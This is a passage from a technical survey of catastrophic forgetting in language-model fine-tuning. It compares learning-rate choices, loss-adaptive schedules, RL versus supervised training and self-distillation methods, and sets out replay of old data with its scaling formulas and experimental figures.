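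Much of the rotation happens early in training, and Joshi and colleagues also saw catastrophic forgetting begin early in a run. Cutting epochs is therefore a poor way to compensate for a learning rate that is too high. Adding epochs at a low rate also has limits. On chemistry, a third epoch brought a small gain with little change in retention, but the model still learned less than it did in two epochs at a higher rate. Smaller batches were more useful. At moderate rates, batches of 16 generally matched or beat larger ones on the new task without more forgetting, probably because they allow more training steps on the same data.

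The rules for choosing a setting also work for choosing a stopping point. A developer can save several checkpoints during a run, test each on the new task and a few old abilities, and keep the one with the highest combined score or the one that gains the most on the new task while staying within the limit on forgetting.

### When a low rate is not enough

Low learning rates work best when the model already has most of what the new task requires. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on facts about invented authors, which it could not have known beforehand. Ordinary SFT raised accuracy from 53.5% to 83.5% but lowered scores on four general tests by an average of 9.6 points. A small fixed rate reduced that drop to 1.5 points, but accuracy reached only 65.8%. Lin and colleagues also report cases where the lower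 rate left a noticeable gap in performance on the new task. Their theoretical upper bound on forgetting has one term that shrinks with the step size and another that depends only on how much the model learns, so it does not guarantee zero forgetting even for very small steps.

Prashant and colleagues respond by changing the rate during the run. They prove that, for plain gradient steps, the forgetting in one step is at most roughly proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss. Their schedule, FINCH, keeps that product constant:

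learning rate = base rate / √(recent average loss)

FINCH raises the learning rate as the loss falls, up to a cap. If the loss falls from 4 to 1, for example, the rate doubles. Training therefore starts at a low rate, while the new material is least familiar to the model, and speeds up as the model learns it. On the invented authors, FINCH reached 83.3% with no average decline on the general tests. Over three tasks and two models, it reduced the total decline from 61.9 points to 3.9, or by 93%.

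These results look very good, but the comparison somewhat favors FINCH. Prashant and colleagues chose the ordinary SFT runs by new-task score alone, a practice that Joshi and colleagues found exaggerates forgetting. A rate between the small one and the chosen one might have done better than either. The model's stated confidence also became less accurate with the schedule, though the decline was smaller than with ordinary SFT.

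Lin and colleagues instead reduce the influence of hard tokens. Their method, TALR, multiplies each token's loss by *p*^(1/τ), where *p* is the probability the model gives the token and τ is the median token loss in the batch. At the higher rate on MedCalc, TALR raised the average general score from 38.1% to 50.2% and lowered accuracy on the calculations from 55.8% to 54.2%. The lower rate alone gave a general score of 69.2% and accuracy of 53.4%, so TALR was no substitute for lowering the rate. On the invented authors, where the hard tokens are the new facts, Prashant and colleagues found that TALR reached only 62.5%. Mixing in old data, where it is available, also makes higher rates more tolerable.

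### Why heavily pretrained models can be harder to update

A learning rate that was safe for one base model may be too high for its successor, even if the two have the same size and design. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model, from different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving with more pretraining. After instruction tuning, however, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and about 2% lower on science questions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens.

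In much smaller models, adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage the longer the model had trained. A simplified linear model shows how this can happen. It learns features one at a time, strongest first, and learning a feature of strength σ lowers the pretraining loss by σ². Noise of size γ in the weights then adds 2*d*γ²σ to the loss through that feature, where *d* is the width of the model. If σ is smaller than 2*d*γ², the noise raises the loss by more than learning the feature lowered it. The features learned last are the weakest, so past some point further pretraining makes the noisy model worse.

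Rofin and colleagues attribute the fragility largely to the learning rate used in pretraining. On a loss surface with curvature *c*, a plain gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − η*c*. If η*c* is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before, so the model can't settle there. At a rate of 0.01, the model can settle only where the curvature is below 200, but at 0.001 the limit rises to 2,000. Developers usually lower the rate toward the end of pretraining, which allows the model to move into sharply curved regions where later changes do more harm.

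The open model SmolLM3-3B fits this account. Its developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and then reduced it. The model's estimated sharpness stayed flat until the reduction began and then rose steeply. Forgetting followed the same pattern when Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints, though they acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The rate reduction is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues reduced the rate to zero in all their small models and still found that those trained longer were more fragile.

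Someone planning an update therefore needs to repeat the learning rate search for each new base model and include rates below the one that worked last time. Continued pretraining complicates this because it often involves raising the rate again after the original schedule has lowered it.

### Tokens that the new data never contains

Even a well-chosen rate applies to every part of the model, and some parts may need a smaller one. As described earlier, Han and colleagues traced much of the forgetting from training on Korean text to the output vectors of tokens that rarely or never appear in it, because the Adam optimizer enlarges their tiny gradients into full-sized steps. The researchers' remedy changes one number in Adam. Leaving out weight decay, Adam's step is

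−η × *m* / (√*v* + ε)

where *m* is a weight's recent average gradient, √*v* is the gradient's recent typical size, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The default ε is 10⁻⁸. Han and colleagues raised it to 10⁻⁴ for the output vectors only. If *m* and √*v* are both 5 × 10⁻⁸, the default gives 83% of a full step, while the larger ε gives 0.05%. A weight with gradients of around 10⁻⁴ still takes half a step, so the output vectors of tokens that do appear in the new data can keep learning.

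The larger ε was tested on eight models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, each trained on 40 million tokens of Korean. In the seven stable cases, it removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on English text and program code, without reducing how much Korean the models learned. The eighth model, Pythia-160M, collapsed at the learning rate that was best for Korean, and there the larger ε made forgetting 22% worse. At a tenth of that rate, it removed 73% of the forgetting. A larger ε therefore still needs a sensible learning rate. Results also varied with the random seed. In two of six runs of Pythia-410M, the larger ε gave little benefit and the model learned less Korean.

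A developer can estimate beforehand whether the problem is likely to arise by counting how often each token appears in the new data, then finding what share of the tokens in typical old text appear fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For Pythia-410M, this share was 34% with mathematics as the new data, 56% with code and 63% with Korean, and the old loss rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively. The shares ranked the three datasets correctly but did not show that Korean would raise the old loss eight times as much as code. This method also can't compare different models.

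A larger ε helps much less when the new data uses familiar vocabulary. With English instruction data, it removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting, because most of the damage was elsewhere in the model. ε also has to be raised before training starts. Han and colleagues tried removing the output vectors' shared drift after training, but this recovered less than 5% of what the model had forgotten. By then the vectors also contained changes that compensated for the drift, so removing the drift alone did not restore the old abilities.

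## Training on demonstrations or on the model's own outputs

The learning rate controls the size of each update to a model, and the training answers help determine its direction. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, training on mathematics problems damaged instruction following when the model copied a larger model's solutions, but not when it learned from the same problems by reinforcement learning. Several groups have since investigated which feature of reinforcement learning prevents this damage, and whether the same protection is possible with only demonstrations.

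### The two objectives

Write π(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x*. The two losses are

SFT loss = − average of log π(*y* | *x*), over answers *y* from an outside source

RL loss = − average of A(*x*, *y*) log π(*y* | *x*), over answers *y* sampled from the model itself

GRPO, the RL method in most of these experiments, samples a group of answers to each question. The standard form of GRPO calculates an answer's advantage, A, by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct and only correct answers earn a reward of 1, with the rest earning 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, so training makes the correct answers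 more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

The losses therefore differ in who writes the training text and in whether training pushes bad answers down. To separate these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on chemistry questions with four methods:

| | Good answers only | Good and bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Text from an outside source | SFT | SimPO |
| Text from the current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |

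In one experiment, SimPO trained a model to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones, all written by other models, while 1–0 Reinforce trained the model only on correct answers it had generated itself. 1–0 Reinforce caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while SimPO gave results similar to SFT. The source of the answers affected forgetting in this experiment, and including incorrect answers made little difference.

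### Distance from the original model

The main experiment in *RL's Razor* used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and three new tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. The RL and SFT runs used the same questions. RL rewarded correct results and did not penalize moving away from the original model. The SFT answers came from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry, and the researchers kept only those that reached the correct result.

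They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs. As the RL models improved on the new task, their average score on six older benchmarks hardly changed. The SFT models lost more of their old abilities the more they learned, most severely in mathematics. SFT on 7- and 14-billion-parameter models showed the same trade-off in chemistry. Comparing many settings is fairer than comparing a single pair of runs, but the lowest SFT learning rate, 1 × 10⁻⁵, was ten times the rate that Lin and colleagues found much less damaging in models of about this size.

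Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far training moves the model's output probabilities. The KL divergence of a distribution *q* from a distribution *p* is

KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = sum over answers *y* of *q*(*y*) log (*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*))

Suppose a question has two correct answers, one long and one short. The original model gives the long answer 30% of the time, the short answer 10%, and a wrong answer 60%. A method that rewards any correct answer can remove the wrong ones and keep the other two in proportion, at 75% and 25%. The KL divergence from the original model is then log(1/0.4) = 0.92. If every demonstration uses the short answer, SFT pushes the model toward giving it 100% of the time, which is also always correct but raises the divergence to log(1/0.1) = 2.30.

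Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding a model's wrong answers and keeping its right answers in the same relative proportions produces the always-correct model that diverges least from the original. They also prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest such solution, under simplifying assumptions that real networks don't fully meet. They call this tendency toward the closest solution RL's razor.

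To test whether divergence predicts forgetting, the researchers needed a task on which they could train hundreds of models to completion. They taught a small image classifier to label handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd digit, so many different labelings were perfect. They measured KL(original ‖ trained) on the new task and fitted one curve to the SFT and RL runs together, which explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). R² was 0.93 for the reverse direction, KL(trained ‖ original), but only 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of how much the weights or internal activations had changed. For the language models, R² for KL(original ‖ trained) was 0.71.

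The researchers also used the classifier to test this explanation directly. For each image, they considered the label distributions that always give a correct answer, calculated which was closest to the original model's, and ran ordinary SFT on labels drawn from it. This "oracle" SFT forgot less than RL did, so SFT can match RL's protection against forgetting, at least in this setting. Language models have no exact equivalent of the oracle because nobody can list every correct answer to an open-ended question.

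### How fresh the samples have to be

The nearest practical substitute is to sample answers from the original model, discard the wrong ones, and run SFT on the rest. By the result above, the remaining answers follow the always-correct distribution closest to the original model's. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested this method, which they call Self-SFT, in *Retaining by Doing* and found that it caused a lot of forgetting. After training on MMLU questions, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost an average of 34.6 points on other tasks with Self-SFT, 28.9 with SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, and only 0.3 with GRPO.

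Choosing a target close to the original model is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting. Self-SFT also ended far from the original model, with a KL divergence of 39.3 compared with 4.1 for GRPO. This is probably because the small models trained twice on a fixed set of answers at a high learning rate (1 × 10⁻⁴), so they learned those particular answers as well as the general tendency to answer correctly. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model did not reach the same score on the new task, even with more epochs.

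Fresh samples helped much more. In a variant called Iterative-SFT, the current model writes new answers at the start of each epoch and is trained on the correct ones. When the new task was instruction following or MMLU, two Qwen models trained this way matched or beat ordinary SFT on that task, with mild forgetting or none. Sampling once per epoch takes less compute than sampling at every step, and Iterative-SFT needs no RL software beyond a way to check answers.

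Lai and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* that RL protects against forgetting because of how it weights updates by reward. Chen and colleagues tested this idea by comparing GRPO with REINFORCE, an older method that samples from the current model but does not compare each answer with others in a group. In the table, the first number is the gain on the new task and the second is the average loss on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

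| Model and new task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
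| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

REINFORCE forgot little on MMLU and the puzzles, so GRPO's comparison within a group can't be the main source of protection against forgetting. Removing GRPO's KL divergence penalty also made little difference, except for Llama models on instruction following. But the weighting may still play some role. On instruction following, Llama gained about as much with REINFORCE as with GRPO but lost more than twice as much. In several other rows of the table, REINFORCE learned far less than GRPO, which makes low forgetting easier to achieve.

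### A model with two peaks

Chen and colleagues use a simple simulation to suggest why the source of the samples matters. Answers are points on a line, and the model's output probability has two bell-shaped peaks. The "old" peak, near −3.5, represents existing abilities and has a weight α of 0.75. The second peak, at 0.5, has the remaining weight of 0.25 and must move to 3.5, where the new task's correct answers are.

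SFT trains on samples from around 3.5. If α is written as 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), so that it stays between 0 and 1, each training step changes *s* in proportion to

(average probability that a training sample came from the old peak) − α

The samples are about seven standard deviations from the old peak, so the first term is practically zero and α falls at every step. With enough training, SFT on the new data alone drives the old peak's weight to zero, even though nothing in the data contradicts the old behavior.

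In the simulation, training stopped once the model's overlap with the new task had risen by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. By then SFT had lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old peak. The RL-like objective, which draws samples from the model itself, moved the second peak into place and left the old one mostly intact.

The result depends on the starting point. If the model begins with only one peak, it has to move or stretch that peak, and the RL-like objective loses slightly more than SFT (0.70 against 0.64). Even with two peaks, the RL-like objective starts to cause forgetting when the new answers are far enough away. The simulation also doesn't include questions, so old and new answers compete for the same probability, whereas a language model can answer chemistry and legal questions differently. The simulation shows one way that forgetting can arise but gives little indication of how much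 to expect.

### Limits of the KL predictor

Chen and colleagues also tested whether KL divergence predicts forgetting in two small language models. GRPO had the lowest divergence and the least forgetting on every task. But across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. In four of six comparisons between SFT and Self-SFT, the method with the larger divergence forgot less.

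Comparisons between tasks were even less reliable. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 0.9 points with a divergence of 34.9 when trained with GRPO on arithmetic puzzles, but 14.0 points with a divergence of only 3.0 when trained with Self-SFT on MMLU. This may be partly because divergence adds up over all the tokens of an answer, so tasks with longer answers tend to produce larger values. Each estimate also came from only 100 examples. Someone updating a model can use divergence on the new task to flag a run that has moved unusually far compared with others on the same task, but this doesn't replace testing old abilities.

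*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) raises another doubt. It compares RL and SFT versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on science questions. The RL model kept more of its earlier abilities than the SFT model, although its KL divergence from the original was larger. To answer the science questions, the original model relied on 297 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. This was about half the total. The RL model still used about 68% of these heads and the SFT model 52%.

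This result is weaker evidence against the predictor than it first seems, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on the old tasks, while *RL's Razor* predicts forgetting from divergence on the new one. Their RL model was also a continuation of their SFT model, so the comparison doesn't show what RL would have done from the original weights. The result does suggest that a model's output probabilities on old tasks can change considerably while its answers stay correct.

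### Self-distillation from demonstrations

RL needs a way to score answers, and many projects have only examples of good ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, introduced SDFT for this situation. (An unrelated method from 2024 has the same name.) It relies on the ability of language models to learn from an example in the prompt without any change to their weights. One training step works as follows:

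1. Take a question *x* and its demonstration *c*. The "student" is the current model, which sees only the question. The "teacher" is a copy that also sees the demonstration, with an instruction to write an answer of its own.
2. The student writes an answer.
3. At every position in that answer, compute the probabilities that the student and the teacher each give to the next token.
4. Adjust the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
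5. Move the teacher's weights 1% to 5% of the way toward the student's.

The loss for one question is

SDFT loss = average of log [π(*y* | *x*) / π_teacher(*y* | *x*, *c*)], over answers *y* sampled from the student

This is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, which is zero when the student answers as if it had seen the demonstration. The researchers got better results by computing the divergence at each token in the opposite direction, from teacher to student.

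The method can work only if the teacher, which is the model given demonstrations, is accurate and close to the original model. On tool use, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems without demonstrations and 100% with them. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT on the same demonstrations.

On chemistry questions, SFT raised the new-task score from 32.1 to 66.2 but lowered the average of six older tests from 65.5 to 53.4. SDFT reached 70.2 on the new task with an average of 64.5 on the old ones. SDFT also did better than SFT on both new and old tasks when the training was in tool use or medicine, and a single model trained with SDFT on the three tasks in sequence kept each skill as it learned the next. In these comparisons, each method's settings were chosen by new-task score alone. When Joshi and colleagues also tuned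 for retention, SFT roughly matched SDFT on two of three tasks.

SDFT has a more distinctive advantage when the demonstrations omit the reasoning. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, which reasons at length before it answers, on medical answers without reasoning. SFT shortened the model's responses from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. SDFT kept the responses at 4,180 tokens and raised accuracy to 43.7%. In SDFT, the student learned from a teacher that still reasoned in the model's usual way, so the brevity of the demonstrations did much less harm.

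SDFT takes about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long. It also needs a model that learns well from its prompt. The 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model learned less chemistry from SDFT than from SFT, while the 7- and 14-billion-weight models scored four and seven points higher with SDFT. SDFT worked poorly for turning a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning, because the teacher's behavior was too close to the model's old behavior to guide such a large change. Students also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text" from teachers that were given a text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

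### Restoring lost behavior after SFT

On-policy training can also repair damage from an earlier update. In October 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab described an experiment in which training on documents had damaged a model's instruction following. To restore it, the researchers used on-policy distillation, in which the updated model answers general prompts and training moves its token probabilities toward those of the earlier version. This method requires a saved copy of the earlier model and a set of prompts, but no old training data or reference answers.

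Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested the same kind of repair after SFT on their three tasks. In chemistry, it raised the IFEval score from 35.3 to 52.9, though the original model had scored 74.3. The average of the six older tests rose from 53.4 to 60.2, while the new-task score barely changed, from 66.2 to 66.0. Models trained on the other two tasks also partly recovered, with almost no loss of the new skill. The repair is probably worth trying on a damaged model before repeating the whole update, and developers can use similar distillation between the stages of a longer pipeline.

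### On-policy training that forgets

*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that sampling from the current model does not guarantee retention. It studies SDPO, a relative of SDFT in which the teacher sees a correct solution from an earlier attempt instead of an expert's demonstration. It compares SDPO with GRPO by training Qwen3-4B-Thinking once with each method on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order.

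| Test | Original | SDPO after mathematics | SDPO after all four | GRPO after all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 32.7 | 56.4 | 34.4 | 57.3 |
| Science | 50.5 | 47.4 | 70.7 | 61.9 |
| Tool use | 48.9 | 52.1 | 9.9 | 57.7 |
| Coding | 56.4 | 57.6 | 61.8 | 64.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 81.6 | 74.5 | 72.2 | 89.5 |
| General knowledge | 86.0 | 85.5 | 84.2 | 88.7 |

SDPO learned mathematics faster than GRPO but then lost almost all of the gain. Its loss in tool use was much worse, with the score falling from 48.5 to 37.4 during training on tool use and then to 9.9 during training on coding. GRPO finished above the original model in every category. In a version of SDPO whose teacher moved 5% of the way toward the student at each step, scores fell to near zero in the third stage, and the model endlessly repeated the formatting command for a final answer.

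Wang, Zhao and colleagues trace the problem to the teacher's target. In the example with long and short answers, suppose a teacher that has seen a short solution gives short answers 80% of the time and long ones 20%. Its answers are always correct, but its divergence from the original model is 1.58, compared with 0.92 for the closest always-correct distribution. The extra 0.67 comes entirely from the preference for short answers, which a reward for correctness would not have required. Because SDPO trains on every token, it can reinforce such a preference many times in each response. If the teacher is then updated to follow the student, the two can reinforce each other's preferences.

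How quickly the teacher changes affects training. In the SDFT experiments, a frozen teacher fell behind the student, while using the current student as the teacher made training unstable. A slowly moving average of the student's weights worked best. With SDPO, no single speed was best for every task, but updating the teacher only every ten steps avoided much of the damage that a fast-changing teacher caused in mathematics.

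A difference in learning rates seriously weakens the comparison with GRPO. SDPO used a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, ten times that of GRPO, so part of its forgetting may have come from larger steps. Because the two methods use different losses, equal rates would not necessarily have produced equal steps, but the study has no run that separates the effect of step size from that of the method itself. The damage also varied by model. After the same four stages, Olmo-3-7B-Think's average score had slipped only from 46.0 to 45.6 with SDPO, while GRPO had raised it to 59.9.

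Training on a single task with SDPO did the most harm to tasks moderately similar to the new one. Training on mathematics lowered scores on graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, while scores on very different tasks often held steady or improved. This is a reason to include tasks similar to the new one among the probes, as well as very different ones.

### What the on-policy advantage amounts to

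The advantage of on-policy training is that it tends to change only what the new task requires. A model that learns from its own correct answers starts from behavior it already has, and fresh samples keep the training data matched to the model as it changes. This tendency weakens when the samples are old, a teacher adds its own preferences, or the training steps are too large. The model must also already succeed sometimes, because a reward for correctness has nothing to reinforce if the model never produces a correct answer. This is common when the update has to teach new facts.

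For tasks with checkable answers that the model sometimes gets right, GRPO performed best in these experiments, and SFT on fresh correct samples each epoch is a simpler alternative. If only demonstrations are available, I would start with carefully tuned SFT and move to SDFT if the model still forgets too much, provided it is large enough to learn well from its prompt. The case for SDFT is stronger when the demonstrations omit reasoning that the model needs to keep.

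## Mixing old data into the update

Replay mixes old data, or text that stands in for it, into the update's training data. The training loss then goes up when the model gets worse at the old material, a correction that is missing when the update uses only new data. Careful tuning and on-policy training also limit forgetting, but they do so by keeping the model close to where it started rather than by training it on the old material.

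### Replay as an extra loss term

The loss for an update with replay is

total loss = new loss + λ × replay loss

The replay loss is the loss on the replayed text, and λ sets how heavily it counts. With *a* and *b* as the gradients of the old and new losses, a plain gradient step now moves the weights by −η(*b* + λ*a*). To first order,

change in old loss ≈ −η (*a* · *b* + λ *a* · *a*)

The product *a* · *a* is a sum of squares, so the added term can only lower the old loss, provided the replayed text represents the old data well.

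In the earlier two-weight example, with *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (−0.5, 1), a step on the new data alone raised the old loss. With λ = 0.5, the combined gradient is (0, 1), so the step leaves the old loss unchanged and lowers the new loss by 0.1, compared with 0.125 without replay. Freezing the first weight would have had the same effect, but replay doesn't require working out which weight to freeze.

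After long pretraining, *a* is close to zero, so replay has almost no effect on the first step. Its effect grows as the weights move away from their pretrained values and the loss on the old data starts to rise.

Many developers put old and new examples in the same batches. If a share *r* of the mixture is old data, the loss is (1 − *r*) × new loss + *r* × old loss, which is equivalent to weighting the old loss by λ = *r* / (1 − *r*) relative to the new loss. A share of 1% gives the old loss about a hundredth of the weight of the new one, and a share of 50% gives them equal weight.

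### Which old data to use

Few developers have the data their model originally learned from, which would be the obvious data to mix in. Some of it was available for Jupiter-N, a version of NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3 Super with 120 billion weights. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes training the model on Welsh, command-line work and British customs. NVIDIA had published its post-training data, so Drayson could include 15,000 of the original instruction-following examples, along with about 10,000 answers and reasoning traces from the unmodified model. Together these made up 22% of the examples but only about 10% of the tokens, because the command-line sessions are long. Replay shares from different projects are comparable only if they use the same unit.

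Jupiter-N scored 90.2 on IFEval both before and after the update, with reasoning on. Its score on school mathematics went from 93.6 to 94.0, and its score on command-line tasks rose from 43.6 to 52.7. These results don't show how much replay contributed, because there was no 120-billion-weight run without it, and the low learning rate may have prevented much of the forgetting.

Drayson's trials on a 4-billion-parameter model are more informative. Without replay, the update lowered the IFEval score from 88.7 to 86.1 and the school mathematics score from 85.8 to 81.7. Mixing in the model's own answers to chat and instruction-following prompts brought IFEval back to 88.2 but left mathematics at 81.1. Other settings also changed between these runs, so the comparison is not controlled, but the results are consistent with replay mainly protecting the abilities it exercises. The abilities that have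 to survive an update, such as mathematics, a second language or refusing dangerous requests, are therefore a guide to what to replay.

When the original data is unavailable, a developer can substitute similar public text or have the model write its own replay text. Marek and colleagues took the second approach with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model whose pretraining data is secret. Chat models learn to write answers rather than users' questions, so they can't easily produce a representative set of conversations. Instead, the researchers gave the model only the special token that marks the start of a text and let it continue. It wrote passages that resembled pretraining data, including the opening of a medical trial report, a discussion of Cinderella and some Python code.

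Self-generated text does not always work. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) report that their self-generated text was not varied enough to make a meaningful difference, though they give no figures. They had more success with a public collection of web pages. A developer who relies on self-generated text should at least check a sample for repetition and missing subjects before training.

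### How much old data to use

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, made the most systematic study of this question. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights and fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, including program code, emails and mathematics. The amount of new data ranged from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and the replay share was 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5%. For each of the 1,500 combinations, they took the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out new text and measured its loss on pretraining data. The results fit this formula:

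pretraining loss after = pretraining loss before + A D^β / ((1 + B*r*) N)^α + E

D is the number of distinct new tokens, N is the number of weights, and *r* is the replay share as a fraction. The researchers fitted the constants A, B, E, α and β separately for each kind of text. The middle term, or forgetting term, grows with D because training on more new data takes longer to reach its best checkpoint. It shrinks as N grows, and replay reduces it as much as multiplying N by 1 + B*r* would.

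For program code from GitHub, A is 85, B is 1,512, α is 0.61, β is 0.33 and E is 0.05. D and N are plain counts (30 million tokens is 3 × 10⁷), and the result is in the same units as the loss. For the largest model, D^β is about 293 and N^α is about 358,000, so the forgetting term without replay is 85 × 293 / 358,000 = 0.070. Replaying 1% old data multiplies the effective number of weights by 1 + 1,512 × 0.01 = 16.1, which divides the term by 16.1^0.61 = 5.5.

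| Weights | Forgetting term, no replay | Forgetting term, 1% replay | Total rise, no replay | Total rise, 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.27 billion | 0.070 | 0.013 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 41 million | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

The total rise in loss includes the constant E, which replay does not reduce, so for the largest model 1% replay removes about four fifths of the forgetting term but only about half of the total rise. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to the learning rate. Pretraining ended at a hundredth of its peak rate, but fine-tuning ran at a constant thirtieth of that peak, which undid some of the benefit of finishing at a low rate. Further training on only old data would also have raised the loss in this way, so lowering the learning rate is a more promising way to reduce E than adding replay.

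Replay beyond 1% brings diminishing returns. With the constants for code, each doubling of the replay share cuts the forgetting term by about a third. The benefit also depends on the new data. By the same formula, 1% replay removes about 96% of the forgetting term for synthetic mathematics problems, which differ greatly from web text, and about half for Wikipedia, which resembles it.

The formula is less precise than these figures make it seem. Its average error for code is 0.51% of the loss, or 0.015 if the loss is about 3, which is larger than the forgetting term for the largest model with 1% replay. The formula is still useful for deciding whether replay is worth using. When the researchers fitted it to models of up to 334 million weights and at most 3 million new tokens, it predicted the pretraining loss of the larger models on more data with an average error of 0.83%.

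The store of old data can be small. One typical run with 1% replay reached its best checkpoint after about 1,800 steps, having used only 600,000 tokens of old text. But longer runs need a larger store, because a model that sees the same few passages many times begins to memorize them, and its loss on other pretraining text rises again.

### Where 1% was not enough

The study behind the 1% rule used small models, mixed in genuine pretraining data, and measured forgetting only by loss. None of the models was an assistant, so the study didn't test whether the rule preserves instruction following or safety behavior. As described earlier, loss on general text can also miss damage to factual knowledge.

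Riemer and colleagues needed far more replay in a setting closer to everyday fine-tuning. They trained chat versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, on 1,000 examples of a writing task such as simplifying text or composing headlines. They used low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to frozen weights. Without replay, the average score on six general tests fell by 15.4 points. Adding one passage of web text per new example, so that replay made up 50% of the training examples, reduced the loss to 5.4 points. Three passages per new example reduced it to 4.6 points, and seven did no better, at 4.9.

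Several differences could explain the gap between 1% and 50%. Riemer and colleagues used substitute data, which contained no chats or instructions, and tested what the models could do instead of measuring loss. Their learning rate may also have been too high. They chose it in preliminary runs on the 3-billion-weight model and used it for every size, but a rate that suits a small model is often too high for a large one. Without replay, forgetting rose from 9.3 points in their smallest model to 20.9 in their largest, whereas Bethune and colleagues found that larger models forgot less. Poor tuning may therefore have caused some of the extra forgetting that replay had to offset.

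A developer who has the original data and is training on raw text can reasonably start with a 1% share of old data. For an assistant whose original data is unavailable, it makes more sense to try shares from about 10% to 50% and choose among them by how much the model gains from the update and how much it retains of its earlier abilities.

### Next-token loss or KL divergence

There are two common ways to compute the replay loss. The first is ordinary next-token loss on the replayed text. The second uses the text only as a set of contexts and penalizes any change in the model's predictions:

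KL replay loss = average of KL(original ‖ current), over the positions in the replayed text

Suppose the original model gives "sunny" a probability of 60% and "cold" 40% after "The weather today is", and the replayed sentence continues with "cold". Next-token loss pushes the probability of "cold" above 40%. The KL loss is zero as long as the model still gives 60% and 40%, whatever word comes next in the text.

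If the original model wrote the replay text, next-token loss and KL loss have the same gradient on average, because a word the model gives a 40% probability will come next 40% of the time. But next-token loss is noisier, since each sentence contains only one of the possible words. If the text came from another source, the gradients differ even on average. Next-token loss then teaches the model to imitate that source from the first step, while the KL loss has a gradient of zero until the model's predictions begin to change.

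Marek and colleagues tested both losses by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They measured forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. The KL loss almost eliminated forgetting, and it worked equally well with self-generated text and with the pretraining data of a different model, OLMo 3. Next-token loss on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay. In an earlier experiment, the researchers used a model with 205 million weights and had its real pretraining data. There, next-token loss was only slightly worse than KL.

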